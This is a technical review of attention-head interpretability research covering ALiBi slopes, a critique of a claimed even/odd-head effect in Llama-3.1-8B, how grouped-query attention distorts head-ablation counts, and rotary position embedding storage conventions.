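In BLOOM-1b7, an open multilingual model with 16 heads per layer, a token 100 places back loses 70.7 points of score in head 0 and 0.39 in head 15. After exponentiation, this multiplies the token's weight by about 2 × 10⁻³¹ in head 0 and by 0.68 in head 15. *When Attention Goes Blind* (Schröder, Gienapp and colleagues, 2026) calculates the distance at which such weights become so small that the computer rounds them to exactly zero. If the query and key add nothing to the score, this distance is 95 to 124 tokens for the steepest head in three families of ALiBi models, and 22,358 tokens for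 the flattest. The slopes are the same in all layers, so head 0 of every BLOOM layer attends only to nearby text, whatever it has learned.

Trained models use this range of slopes. Schröder and colleagues trained small models with different sets of slopes and tested whether they could find a fact hidden in a document. Within the length seen in training, models with the standard slopes scored 0.65 out of 1, compared with 0.46 for models without steep slopes and 0.45 for models with only steep slopes. They conclude that retrieval needs both steep and flat slopes, and that the flattest heads act as retrieval heads. Retrieval heads in an ALiBi model could therefore tend to have high numbers, but the explanation would be their slopes, which the numbers only identify.

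*Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers* (Schallon, 2026) reports that between 31 and 44 per cent of the heads in four BLOOM models attend mostly to the first token. These heads cluster at high numbers, 9 to 15 in the models with 16 heads per layer and roughly 20 to 30 in those with 32. This is good evidence that the slopes are involved, because the cluster recurs across models and ALiBi sets each head's slope by its number. Schallon attributes the cluster to the steepest distance penalties, but the paper's list of slopes shows that high-numbered heads have the flattest. A more plausible explanation is that only heads with flat penalties can still attend to the first token when it is far away.

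The same paper also links heads across layers. Schallon retrained some heads of BLOOM-1b7 on web text and watched others whose weights did not change. Between the third and fifteenth pass over the data, the mean change in the attention patterns of the four watched heads numbered 15 rose from 0.083 to 0.154. Schallon attributes this to heads with the same number reading the same slice of the layer's input projection, but every head reads the whole residual stream, and earlier output projections have already mixed the heads' results. By design, all heads numbered 15 share only their slope, and four heads are too few to establish much.

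### The even and odd heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct

The best-known claim about head numbers concerns a Llama model, which uses RoPE, so none of this applies to it. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025) studies why Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct sometimes answers that 9.11 is bigger than 9.8. The error depended on the wording around the question. The model was wrong in all 1,000 runs when the prompt had "Q:" before the question and "A:" after it, and right in all 1,000 when the prompt added only "Answer:" after the question.

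Sandoval then copied activations from the successful prompt into the failing one. Copying an entire layer's output produced gibberish. Copying only the attention output at layer 10 corrected the answer, again in all 1,000 runs. Doing the same at layer 9 or 11 did not correct it.

Sandoval next split the 32 heads of layer 10 into 16 even-numbered and 16 odd-numbered heads and copied subsets of each. Copying any eight or more even heads repaired the answer every time, but copying seven or fewer never did. Copying odd heads never repaired it, even when Sandoval copied all 16. The paper concludes that even heads handle numerical comparison and that transformers may organise computation by head number in general. NYU Tandon's *Researchers fix Llama-3.1-8B reasoning errors with 8 even attention heads* repeats the claim and adds that accuracy improved by 60 per cent. In the paper, however, errors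 fall from 100 per cent to zero, and the 60 per cent in its abstract is the share of the attention pattern that Sandoval had to replace for the repair to work.

### Could the result be a real property of the model?

GQA does not explain why even and odd heads would differ. Every KV group in Llama-3.1-8B contains two even and two odd heads. Group 1, for example, has heads 4 to 7. All the heads in a group use the same keys and values, so a difference between even and odd heads would have to come from their queries and output blocks. RoPE doesn't explain the difference either, because it treats all heads alike.

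Luck is not a good explanation either. Suppose training had assigned numerical comparison to two heads in every KV group. There are six ways to choose two heads out of four, so eight groups allow 6⁸, or 1,679,616, combinations. These are all equally likely, since a head's place within its group is arbitrary. Only two of them separate even-numbered heads from odd-numbered ones, so the chance of such a split is about one in 840,000. Without the restriction to two per group, the chance falls to two in 601 million. Someone looking for patterns might also have noticed other neat divisions, such as the first half of the heads against the second, but counting a handful of these would still leave the chance very small.

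The threshold at eight heads is itself strange. There are 12,870 ways to choose eight of the 16 even heads and 11,440 ways to choose seven, and according to the paper, every set of eight succeeds and every set of seven fails. Suppose each head pushes the model towards the right answer by some amount, and the answer changes when the total passes a certain level. Then the eight weakest heads together must push harder than the seven strongest, so the seven strongest could be at most 14 per cent stronger on average. The heads would have to be almost equally useful, even though their weights started out random and then went through training.

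Sandoval offers another explanation, based on a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a layer's activity into many separate features. In this account, the right answer needs five numerical features, each even head contributes to two or three of them, and it takes eight heads to guarantee all five. This doesn't fit the paper's result that every set of seven even heads fails to repair the answer. If every set of eight heads covers a given feature, at most seven of the 16 heads can lack it, so a set of seven misses that feature only if it consists of exactly those seven. With five features, no more than five of the 11,440 sets of seven could miss anything, and the other 11,435 or more should repair the answer.

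### How much evidence is there?

Sandoval ran the model at temperature 0, where it always chooses the most probable next token. The same prompt with the same intervention should then give the same answer every time, apart from rare rounding differences. A thousand repetitions show that the computer is reliable, but they provide about as much information about the model as one run does. The paper's 95 per cent confidence interval for the repair, 99.7 to 100 per cent, assumes 1,000 independent trials. For one success in one trial, the standard exact interval is 2.5 to 100 per cent. Independent evidence would have to come from other pairs of numbers, other wordings or other models.

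Some of the reported error rates are also hard to reconcile with the method. An appendix compares six models, with ten runs each at temperature 0, and lists rates such as 95, 85 and 25 per cent, but ten runs can only produce multiples of 10 per cent.

The number of runs raises a similar problem. The methods section describes testing every combination of one to 16 heads, separately for even and odd heads, with 50 trials for each. That would be 131,070 combinations and 6,553,500 runs. But the paper also mentions "more than 3,000" trials in total and a computing time of four to five hours on one graphics processor, handling one prompt at a time. Finishing all 6,553,500 runs in five hours would require 364 per second. Sandoval more likely made 50 runs for each size of subset, or 1,600 altogether. In that case Sandoval tested only a sample of the combinations, and "any eight even heads" is an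 extrapolation from that sample.

The paper contradicts itself on several central points as well:

| Question | One passage | Another passage |
|---|---|---|
| Can a single even head repair the answer? | Yes, in every run, according to a chart of individual heads | No, according to the table of interventions and the threshold of eight |
| How many heads does the repair need? | All 32, with no subset achieving even partial success | Any eight even heads |
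| Does the prompt with "Q:" and "A:" work? | No, it always fails | Yes, an appendix gives it as the prompt that always succeeds |
| Does the repair generalise to other numbers? | Yes, to four of five pairs | The error occurs in two of five pairs, and the repair works for one of them |

Some of these inconsistencies may be left over from earlier drafts. For instance, the introduction could describe the work before Sandoval tested the even heads separately. The contradiction about single heads is harder to excuse, because the chart and the threshold are in the same figure. The disagreement about the prompt matters even more, because the whole experiment is copying from a prompt that works into one that fails.

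The model answered three of the five pairs correctly without the repair, so those pairs can't show whether it generalises. The repair worked on one of the other two pairs, 9.8 and 9.11, and failed on the other, 10.9 and 10.11. The evidence for the even heads therefore comes from one question about one pair of numbers.

Sandoval also suggests that using only eight heads could save 75 per cent of the attention computation in numerical tasks. The experiment doesn't support this, because it copied the outputs of eight heads from another run while the other 24 remained active. It didn't test whether the model could do without those 24.

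### What the intervention may have changed

The paper describes the key intervention in two ways. In some passages, Sandoval replaces the attention weights, which changes which positions the heads attend to but keeps the values from the failing prompt. In others, Sandoval replaces the attention output, which brings in information from the successful prompt. Results from one intervention would not apply to the other.

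Both versions also have an alignment problem. Sandoval matched the two prompts by position and replaced only the positions that exist in both. One prompt begins with "Q:", so the same position holds different words in the two prompts. A head may therefore have received a result it had computed for another word.

If Sandoval patched outputs, the hook may also have been placed after the output projection, in which case the supposed even heads would be alternating blocks of residual-stream coordinates. This hypothesis would explain why the result shows no trace of the KV groups. It would not explain the alternation, because there is no more reason to expect training to favour alternate blocks of coordinates than alternate heads. A mistake in the code that selects the subsets or scores the answers could explain the alternation more directly.

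The paper links to an anonymous code repository that could settle the matter, but its addresses for the precomputed activations and interactive demonstration still contain the placeholder "YOUR-USERNAME". There appears to be no published replication. The parity claim is currently unsupported. The architecture gives no reason to expect it, it is very unlikely to arise by chance, and the published evidence is too inconsistent to overcome either objection. The narrower finding, that changing the attention in layer 10 can alter this particular answer, may well be right.

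### Two tests that would decide it

A replication could start by swapping every even-numbered head with its odd neighbour. The analyst would confirm that the reordered model still gives the same answers, then run the original script on it. If the originally even heads produce the effect, the odd-numbered heads should now repair the answer. If the even-numbered heads still repair it, the effect comes from the script.

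This test can expose a fault in the code, but it cannot show that the division into even and odd heads is special. To show that, the analyst needs to compare it with random divisions of the same size. Sandoval included a random control in a separate experiment on eight neurons, but for the heads tested only the even-odd division, which is one of about 300 million ways to split 32 heads in half.

As a control, the analyst would draw, say, 1,000 random sets of 16 heads, with two from each KV group, so that each set matches the even set in size and in its use of keys and values. The analyst would patch each set and then the 16 heads left out of it, once per prompt, over many pairs of numbers that the model gets wrong. The analyst should choose the pairs in advance and place the hook before the output projection.

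If Sandoval's claim is correct, a random set should repair the answer when it contains at least eight even heads, as 62 per cent of such sets do, and fail otherwise. Any odd heads in the set should not prevent the repair, because patching all 32 heads works in the paper. In 24 per cent of the divisions, both halves contain exactly eight even heads, and both should work. If the repair instead depends on one particular head, half of the random sets will contain it and succeed, however many even heads they include. If nearly all random sets repair the answer, the repair depends on the number of patched heads, and the failure of the 16 odd heads needs another explanation.

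## Which heads share keys and values?

The query heads in one KV group use the same keys and values, so their behaviour is correlated and one intervention can disable them all. Some published findings about "heads" change considerably depending on whether the paper counts query heads or KV heads.

### What sharing guarantees

*BELT* (2026), a method for compressing stored keys and values, writes the contribution of a whole KV group as a single sum. In the notation of the earlier formulas, with i running over the query heads in the group:

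contribution of KV group j at t = Σᵢ Oᵢ Σₛ Aᵢ(t,s) Vⱼ xₛ

Vⱼ appears in every term, so zeroing the values of KV head j zeroes the output of every query head in the group, as in the earlier example of KV head 1. Zeroing the keys instead makes all scores zero, so softmax gives every token the same weight. Each query head then outputs the plain average of the values and still writes to the residual stream.

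Heads that share keys can still have different attention patterns. If head 5's query were the exact negative of head 4's, the two heads would rank the tokens in opposite order. But if the shared keys don't encode some property of a token, none of the heads can attend to tokens based on that property.

Heads that share keys and values have more similar outputs by design. In an untrained model, attention is usually spread almost evenly across tokens, so all four heads of a KV group in Llama-3.1-8B output nearly the same average of the same values, while heads in other groups average different values. A chart of the similarity between head outputs would therefore show eight blocks of four before any training.

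Such charts also exaggerate the contrast between groups. Jin, Song and colleagues (*Align Attention Heads Before Merging Them*, 2024) ran Llama-2-7B, an MHA model, on 128 texts and found that the keys and values of different heads were almost at right angles to each other. The similarity rose markedly when they rotated the heads' coordinates to match as closely as possible without changing the model's output.

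Suppose two tokens have values (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a head weights them 0.6 and 0.4, so it outputs (0.6, 0.4). A second head has the same weights, but its value matrix rotates everything by 90 degrees, so its values are (0, 1) and (−1, 0) and its output is (−0.4, 0.6). The two outputs are at right angles, yet if the second head's output block reverses the rotation, both heads write the same vector to the residual stream. This problem arises only between heads in different KV groups, because heads in the same group share a value matrix. A fair comparison uses the vectors that the heads write to the residual stream, after each head's output block.

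There is also evidence that query heads in a group are more than copies of each other. *Cost-Optimal Grouped-Query Attention for Long-Context Modeling* (2025) trained 1.2-billion-parameter models with different numbers of query and KV heads. Adding query heads, which would not have helped if they were only copies, reduced the error more than adding the same number of KV heads, although both add the same number of parameters.

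### Pythia and Qwen2.5 in query heads

The clearest case where the unit matters is Venkatesh's comparison of Pythia (MHA) with Qwen2.5 (GQA). His conclusion that GQA concentrates circuits into one or two heads rests on three tasks: indirect objects (the John and Mary task), induction (continuing a repeated random sequence) and factual recall. The table gives the number of ablations that did 80 per cent damage:

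| Model | Query / KV heads per layer | Indirect objects | Induction | Recall, model's own facts | Recall, shared facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 / 12 | 5 | more than 20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 16 / 16 | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 / 32 | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14 / 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 12 / 2 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 / 4 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

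A model's own facts are those it answered correctly, and shared facts are those that all three models in its family answered correctly. Pythia has 84 shared facts and Qwen2.5 has 230, so the last column compares the families on different sets of facts. Pythia-160M could not do the induction task at all, so its entry for that task is meaningless.

An ablation removes one query head in Pythia. In Qwen2.5, according to the paper, it removes a whole group of query heads, seven in the 0.5B and 7B models and six in the 1.5B model.

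The list of the five most important heads for indirect objects confirms this reading:

| Model | Layer | Top five heads | KV group that contains them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 23 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0 to 6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 6 to 11 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0 to 6 |

In each model, all five lie in one KV group. Even if the top five had to be in the same layer, this would happen by chance in all three models only about once in 3.7 million tries. A much simpler explanation is that "ablating head 6" and "ablating head 7" were the same operation, so the heads tied and the code listed them in numerical order. The top heads for factual recall fit this explanation too, since each is the first query head of its KV group (head 7 in the smallest Qwen2.5 model, head 6 in the middle one and head 0 in the largest). With exact ties, the 7B list above should start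 at head 0 instead of head 1, but small rounding differences could account for that.

The top five "heads" of each Qwen2.5 model are therefore one KV head counted five times. Venkatesh's results look different when the unit is a query head:

| Model | Indirect objects | Induction | Recall, own facts | Recall, shared facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 7 | 7 to 14 | 7 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6 | 6 to 36 | 6 | 6 |
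| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 | 7 to 42 | 7 | 7 |

For indirect objects, the order of the families reverses. Pythia lost 80 per cent of its performance after two to five query heads were removed, and Qwen2.5 after six or seven. The effect sizes change in a similar way. The most damaging ablation lowered the model's preference for the correct name by 0.77, 1.86 and 0.95 in the three Qwen2.5 models, and by 0.11, 0.23 and 0.25 in Pythia. Venkatesh describes the Qwen2.5 drops as four to eight times as large. Per query head removed, they are 0.11, 0.31 and 0.14.

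This division is crude, because one of the six or seven heads may perform the whole task. The recount gives the number of query heads removed in the experiment, which is an upper limit on the number that had to be removed. Venkatesh could still be right that a single head is responsible, but ablating the whole group cannot show this.

The induction figures are ranges because Venkatesh ranked heads for this task by their individual attention patterns. The six heads he ablated in Qwen2.5-1.5B could belong to anywhere from one to six KV groups, so the ablation silenced between 6 and 36 query heads. The comparable Pythia model required ablating 22. Qwen may therefore have required far fewer query heads than Pythia, about as many, or more, and only the list of ablated heads would show which.

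Part of the factual-recall gap remains. On shared facts, the count is six or seven query heads in Qwen2.5, compared with 50 in Pythia-1.4B and 93 in Pythia-6.9B. Pythia-160M's count of 135 is less informative because that model has only 144 heads. On the models' own facts, Pythia still has the higher count at the middle size (36, against 6 for Qwen2.5) but the lower count at the largest (4, against 7).

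The ablation count for Qwen2.5-0.5B is also uncertain, because the paper's results table and one sentence give one ablation, while another sentence gives eight. Eight fits better with the finding that the model still answers 12.7 per cent of the questions after ablations in layers 0 and 4 together. Eight ablations would have removed between 14 and 56 query heads.

### The bottleneck in layer 0

The most striking result is that factual recall collapsed in the two larger Qwen2.5 models after ablation in layer 0, with 97.2 per cent damage in the 1.5B model and 92.8 per cent in the 7B model. According to the text, these figures come from ablating a single KV head, but according to the table caption, they come from ablating every head in the layer. A single KV head serves six of the layer's 12 query heads in the 1.5B model and seven of 28 in the 7B model. Only one ablation was needed to reach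 80 per cent damage, which supports the version in the text.

Counting differently does not account for this bottleneck. Removing all the heads in any one layer of Pythia-1.4B (16 heads) or Pythia-6.9B (32 heads) did at most 30 per cent damage on shared facts. However, MHA models can also have bottlenecks, since removing layer 16 did 100 per cent damage on the facts that Pythia-6.9B itself had learned.

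It is less clear that the bottleneck is a circuit for recalling facts. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, one KV head in layer 0 matters most for both factual recall and identifying indirect objects, as does one KV head in the 7B model. Every later layer uses layer 0's output, so removing half or a quarter of that layer's attention might garble the input to the rest of the model. Venkatesh's control ablations in other layers show that the location matters, but they cannot rule this out. Better controls would be to ablate the other KV heads in layer 0 and to test a task that needs neither facts nor names, such as predicting ordinary text.

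GQA may not be the cause either. Venkatesh acknowledges that the families also differ in their training, and he had Pythia complete sentences but Qwen2.5 answer questions. Their layers are also designed differently. In Pythia, a layer's attention heads and feed-forward network process the same input in parallel, while in Qwen2.5 the feed-forward network receives the result of attention. Damage to attention in layer 0 therefore affects that layer's feed-forward network in Qwen2.5 but not in Pythia, regardless of how many heads share keys.

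GQA makes keys and values easier to study because there are fewer KV heads to examine. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) describes it as a simplification that its image-and-text models have far fewer KV heads than query heads. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for example, has four KV heads per layer for 28 query heads. But a study of what that model's heads attend to and write still has to cover 28 attention patterns and 28 output blocks per layer.

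### Fifteen heads or nine?

Sharing also affects studies that never ablate a KV head. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, studied how models arrive at 7 when given "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=?". They used path patching, a form of activation patching that passes the changed value only along selected connections. In their account, previous-token heads detect that each example's answer is one too high, function-induction heads carry this "+1" to the final question, and consolidation heads in the last layers determine the answer.

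For Llama-3-8B, the paper lists 15 heads. Each KV head in this model serves four query heads, which gives the following groups:

| Layer | Listed heads | Role | KV head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 1 | Consolidation | 0 |
| 30 | 25 | Consolidation | 6 |
| 29 | 10, 11 | Consolidation | 2 |
| 28 | 16, 17, 18 | Consolidation | 4 |
| 26 | 2 | Function induction | 0 |
| 24 | 10, 11 | Previous token | 2 |
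| 23 | 13, 15 | Function induction | 3 |
| 22 | 25, 27 | Previous token | 6 |
| 21 | 7 | Previous token | 1 |

Wherever the list contains more than one head from a layer, those heads all share a KV head. This gives seven same-layer pairs, three in layer 28 and one each in layers 29, 24, 23 and 22. Each head shares its KV head with three of the other 31 heads in its layer, so random placement would produce about 0.7 sharing pairs on average (7 × 3/31). The chance that all seven would share is about one in 1.8 million.

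*Selective LoRA for Visual Tokens and Attention Heads* (2025) uses the floor(i/r) rule to map selected query heads to KV heads, counting each KV head once per layer. By that count, the 15 query heads in this list use nine KV heads.

Ye and colleagues made similar lists for three other models. Mistral-7B has groups of four and Gemma-2-9B groups of two. Llama-2-7B uses MHA, so its heads share nothing, and dividing them into imaginary groups of four provides a control:

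| Model | Listed heads | Pairs in the same layer | Pairs in the same group | Expected by chance | Key-value units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 15 | 7 | 7 | 0.7 | 9 |
| Mistral-7B | 12 | 21 | 6 | 2.0 | 7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 18 | 9 | 3 | 0.6 | 15 |
| Llama-2-7B (imaginary groups) | 16 | 18 | 1 | 1.7 | 15 |

Random placement would give at least six shared pairs in Mistral-7B about 0.9 per cent of the time, and at least three in Gemma-2-9B about 1.5 per cent of the time. The control shows no clustering. One Mistral head appears in layer 30 in the list and layer 31 in a chart, but either position gives six shared pairs and seven units.

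Path patching may itself produce this clustering. It compares a head's output on two prompts. If the shared values at some token differ between the prompts, the output changes in every head of the group that attends to that token. Once a KV head has learned to carry useful information, all of its query heads are more likely to pass the threshold for the list. The number of query heads listed from a group therefore depends partly on the architecture, even though the information the KV head carries is learned.

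Heads that share keys and values can still write different things. Ye and colleagues added each head's output to a plain prompt and recorded which numbers it made more likely. In Gemma-2-9B, heads 4 and 5 of layer 41 share a KV head, but one suppresses answers other than the original number and the other promotes them. In Mistral-7B, heads 8 and 10 of layer 30 share a KV head, but the first suppresses the original number and the second promotes larger ones. In Llama-3-8B, however, heads 13 and 15 of layer 23 share a KV head and both promote the numbers one below and one above the original.

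The paper's main claim, that several heads each contribute a distinct piece of the "+1", is based on six function-induction heads in Gemma-2-9B. Those six belong to six different KV groups, so the claim passes this check. The claim is weaker for Llama-3-8B, where two of the three function-induction heads share keys and values and write much the same output. Saying that 15 separate heads take part in that model would overstate the number of independent parts.

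*Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) is one of the few papers that check for this kind of overlap. It found an average of 1.5 retrieval heads per group of four in Llama-3.1 and 2.1 per group of seven in a Qwen model, with fewer than 4 per cent of groups consisting entirely of retrieval heads. It concludes that its detection method isn't an artifact of sharing.

These figures rule out a method that labels whole groups at once, but retrieval heads could still be clustered. The averages presumably cover only groups with at least one retrieval head. If 5 per cent of all heads were retrieval heads, placed at random, such groups of four would average 1.08 retrieval heads. The average would reach 1.5 if the share were about 27 per cent. Whether 1.5 is high therefore depends on how common retrieval heads are in the model.

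### Does GQA make trained heads more alike?

Comparing models that differ only in their attention design is more informative than comparing Pythia with Qwen2.5. Khan, Khaquan and colleagues (2024) did this with vision transformers, which process images, in *Beyond Uniform Query Distribution*. They converted MHA models to GQA by averaging the keys and values of neighbouring heads, then trained them for one pass over a large image collection. In their heat maps, GQA heads in the same group produce very similar outputs, which appear as blocks, while MHA heads show no such blocks.

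This is the pattern that shared values should produce, but the evidence is limited. The paper gives no numbers for the similarity, and models trained with GQA from the start may behave differently from converted ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that the similarity contributes to GQA's lower accuracy. When they disrupted the similarity by subtracting random noise, accuracy fell further on all four image datasets, for example from 67.7 to 66.8 per cent on one with the largest model. Noise lowers accuracy by itself, so this result does not show whether the similarity does too.

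O'Neill, Clancy and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank Key Value Attention*, provide a better-controlled comparison. They trained language models from scratch on the same data with MHA, GQA, multi-query attention (one KV head for the whole layer) and a new design of their own. To compare heads, they multiplied each head's query matrix by its key matrix. The product determines the score that the head gives to any pair of tokens. They measured the similarity of every two products and summarised the results as an effective number of different heads:

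effective number = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here the pᵢ are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities, divided by their sum. Two unrelated heads count as 2, two identical ones as 1, and two with a similarity of 0.5 as 1.75. The paper reports this number as a percentage of all heads, both for the products themselves and after subtracting the average product. For models with 2.5 billion parameters and 18 heads per layer, the results were:

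| Design | KV heads | As measured | After subtracting the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHA | 18 | 98.9% | 94.0% |
| GQA | 6 | 95.4% | 91.7% |
| Multi-query attention | 1 | 86.2% | 91.0% |

If the three query heads in each GQA group were copies of one another, the first figure for GQA would be 33 per cent. It is 95.4 per cent, so the heads are very far from copies. The paper also gives GQA figures for a model with 128 million parameters, but these are estimates based on the larger model, not measurements.

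However, an untrained model with a single KV head would also score close to 100 per cent, because random query matrices are almost unrelated to each other, and so are their products with a shared key matrix. High percentages are therefore not evidence that training preserved diversity despite the shared keys. The decline to 86.2 per cent must have happened during training, which made the queries more alike in the directions that the shared keys use.

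O'Neill and colleagues interpret the rise from 86.2 to 91.0 per cent after subtraction as compensation, meaning that queries become more diverse when heads have to share keys. But subtracting the average can produce such a rise by itself. Suppose 18 heads all have a similarity of 0.5 with one another, so that their effective number is 42 per cent of the total. Subtracting the average removes what they have in common and leaves 17 equal directions, or 94 per cent, the highest possible value after subtraction. This rise would occur without any compensation. Measuring the query matrices directly in the different designs would be a better test.

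The measure also excludes values and output blocks, so it provides no evidence about whether GQA concentrates circuits. Testing that would require repeating Venkatesh's ablations on matched models like these.

A third line of evidence comes from *ProxyAttn* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025), which speeds up the processing of long texts by skipping blocks of tokens that matter little. To find these blocks with less computation, it averages the queries and keys of many heads into a "proxy" head and uses that head's scores for all of them. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one proxy was enough for all 32 heads, while a Qwen2.5 model with 28 heads needed about four. The paper suggests that the difference may come from Qwen2.5's larger groups, which have seven query heads per KV head compared with four in Llama, but it does not test this.

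The suggestion is doubtful. In Llama, a single proxy stands in for heads from eight different KV groups, so the similarity among heads extends well beyond those that share keys. And if sharing made heads alike, a model with fewer KV heads should need fewer proxies, not more. The paper's experiment with Llama-3.1-70B also counts against the suggestion. That model has 64 query heads and, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, eight KV heads, so its groups of eight are even larger than Qwen2.5's. One proxy still worked reasonably well, scoring 62.2 on a long-text test compared with 65.0 for full attention. Some other difference between Llama and Qwen is a more likely explanation.

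### Ablating and counting in a GQA model

To attribute an effect to one query head, an analyst has to intervene on something that belongs to that head alone, such as its query or its slice of the input to the output projection. Shared keys and values can be used this way only if the software has first made a separate copy for each query head.

In *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) replace a head's query with its average over 50 sample prompts, before RoPE rotates it, and leave the keys and values untouched for the rest of the group. The affected head can no longer adapt its search to the prompt, but it still writes to the residual stream. Replacing the queries of 50 selected heads in Qwen3-8B reduced the model's answer score from 0.401 to zero, while replacing those of randomly chosen heads left it between 0.358 and 0.402.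 Recall of facts from training and simple arithmetic stayed at their normal level. The layer-0 result lacks this kind of check.

Their random control has the same number of query heads as the selected set but samples them from the whole model. In Qwen3-8B, the selected heads are mostly in late layers, so a stricter control would match the number selected in each layer. It would also match the number of KV groups, since five heads from one group may overlap in function more than five from different groups.

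If the intervention acts on a KV head, the paper should state how many query heads it affects. *Periodic Weak Spots* (2026), for example, explains that one knockout in a layer with 16 query heads and four KV heads replaces the outputs of four query heads, or 512 numbers, and that in a model with one KV head it replaces the outputs of all 16.

The full test is small enough to run on Qwen2.5-1.5B. The analyst would first ablate query heads 6 to 11 of layer 0 one at a time to see whether a single head accounts for the effect. Ablating all six together should then reproduce the damage from zeroing the values of KV head 1. The last step is to ablate other sets of six heads from the same layer. There are 924 ways to choose six of its 12 query heads, and only two of them are complete KV groups. If most of the mixed sets do as much damage as heads 6 to 11, the model depends on the amount of attention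 in layer 0 and not on that KV head. To compare the result with Pythia-1.4B, the analyst should ablate six heads in one Pythia layer and then eight in a second run, because six heads are half of a layer in Qwen2.5 but only three eighths of one in Pythia.

Significance tests need a similar adjustment. Most tests treat each head as an independent observation, which exaggerates the evidence when heads in a group resemble each other. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent observations that n heads are worth for estimating an average, when they come in groups of r and heads within a group have a correlation of ρ:

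effective number of heads = n / (1 + (r − 1)ρ)

A layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 32 query heads (n = 32), and each group of four shares keys and values (r = 4). If heads in the same group are uncorrelated, the 32 heads are equivalent to 32 independent observations. With a correlation of 0.5 they are equivalent to 12.8, and with perfect correlation to only 8.

A shuffling test can allow for this without an estimate of ρ. Suppose a paper claims that heads with a certain score also matter for a certain task. The analyst keeps the scores of each KV group together, shuffles the groups at random within their layer, and counts how often the shuffled scores match the heads' importance for the task as well as the real scores do. Shuffling single heads is appropriate only when the question is whether heads cluster by group, as in the recount of the off-by-one lists.

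Shuffling whole groups leaves few possible arrangements. A layer with two KV heads, as in Qwen2.5-1.5B, has only two arrangements, so a single layer can't give a p-value below 0.5. The evidence has to come from many layers or from several separately trained models.

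## What rotary position embedding puts into attention patterns

Rotary position embedding (RoPE) pairs dimensions within a head, whereas GQA ties whole heads together. All heads use the same rotary pairs and speeds, so the same features tend to appear in the plots of many heads. Researchers have interpreted several of these features as functions, but each comes partly from the rotation and partly from training.

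### Why only the distance matters

Take a single rotary pair in which, before rotation, the query's arrow has length |q| and angle α and the key's arrow has length |k| and angle β. If the query is at position m and the key at position n, RoPE turns the arrows by mθ and nθ, where θ is the pair's speed in radians per token. The dot product of two arrows is the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them, so the pair contributes:

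|q||k| cos((α + mθ) − (β + nθ)) = |q||k| cos(pθ − φ)

Here p = m − n is the distance between the tokens, and φ = β − α is the angle from the query to the key before rotation. Each pair of dimensions contributes a term that depends on the tokens' positions only through p. The score of a head of width 128 is the scaled sum of the terms from its 64 pairs, so it also depends on the positions only through p.

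The lengths and φ depend on the learned query and key matrices and on the tokens themselves. *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (2026) says a position encoding should allow different scores for different tokens and for the same token in different positions. A rotary pair does both, because its contribution depends on the tokens' content (through the lengths and φ) and on their distance (through pθ). So a dimension is "positional" or "semantic" only to a degree.

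For a head of width d, the speed of pair f and the number of tokens it needs for a full turn, its wavelength, are:

θ_f = b^(−2f/d)

wavelength of pair f = 2π b^(2f/d)

The pair number f runs from 0 to d/2 − 1, and b is a constant called the base. The base was originally 10,000, and some later models use larger values such as 500,000. For pair 60 in a head of width 128, the exponent 2f/d is 0.9375, so a full turn takes 2π × 5,623, or about 35,000, tokens at base 10,000 and about 1.4 million at base 500,000. A full turn of pair 0 takes 6.3 tokens at either base. Over a text of 4,096 tokens at base 10,000, pair 0 turns 652 times and pair 60 turns only 42 degrees.

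Some models depart from the plain formula, so an analyst should read the rotation frequencies from the model's own code. Llama 3.1, for instance, rescales its frequencies individually to handle longer texts, according to OLMo-core's *Source code for olmo_core.nn.rope*.

### Neighbouring columns or two distant bands

The formula numbers the pairs but doesn't determine where their members are stored in the file, and software uses two conventions. Interleaved storage puts pair f in columns 2f and 2f + 1. Split storage puts the first members of all pairs in the first half of the head and the second members in the second half, so in a 128-dimensional head, pair f occupies columns f and f + 64.

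| Pair | Interleaved columns | Split columns | Wavelength, base 10,000 | Wavelength, base 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 64 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 16 | 32, 33 | 16, 80 | 63 | 167 |
| 32 | 64, 65 | 32, 96 | 628 | 4,443 |
| 48 | 96, 97 | 48, 112 | 6,283 | 118,000 |
| 60 | 120, 121 | 60, 124 | 35,000 | 1.4 million |
| 63 | 126, 127 | 63, 127 | 54,000 | 2.6 million |

*Rotary Embeddings* (2021), by the research group EleutherAI, includes code for both conventions. *RotaryEmbedding* in ONNX, a common format for exchanging models, has one setting for selecting the convention and another for models that rotate only some of a head's dimensions.

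If pair 60 has unusually large values, a heat map of the queries shows one thick line under interleaved storage and two thin lines 64 columns apart under split storage, but the attention scores are identical. Interleaved storage always pairs an even column with an odd one, which is unrelated to whether a head's number is even or odd.

Converting a model from one convention to the other requires reordering the rows of its query and key matrices, because each row produces one column of the queries or keys. Meta's Llama code expects interleaved storage, while Hugging Face's widely used Transformers library expects split storage. The forum thread *Why llama weight in huggingface need to do permute on wq/wk* reproduces the conversion function. For each head, the function arranges the 128 rows in a grid of 64 adjacent pairs, swaps the grid's two axes and flattens the result. Row 120 moves to place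 60 and row 121 to place 124. The function leaves the value and output matrices alone, since RoPE doesn't rotate values.

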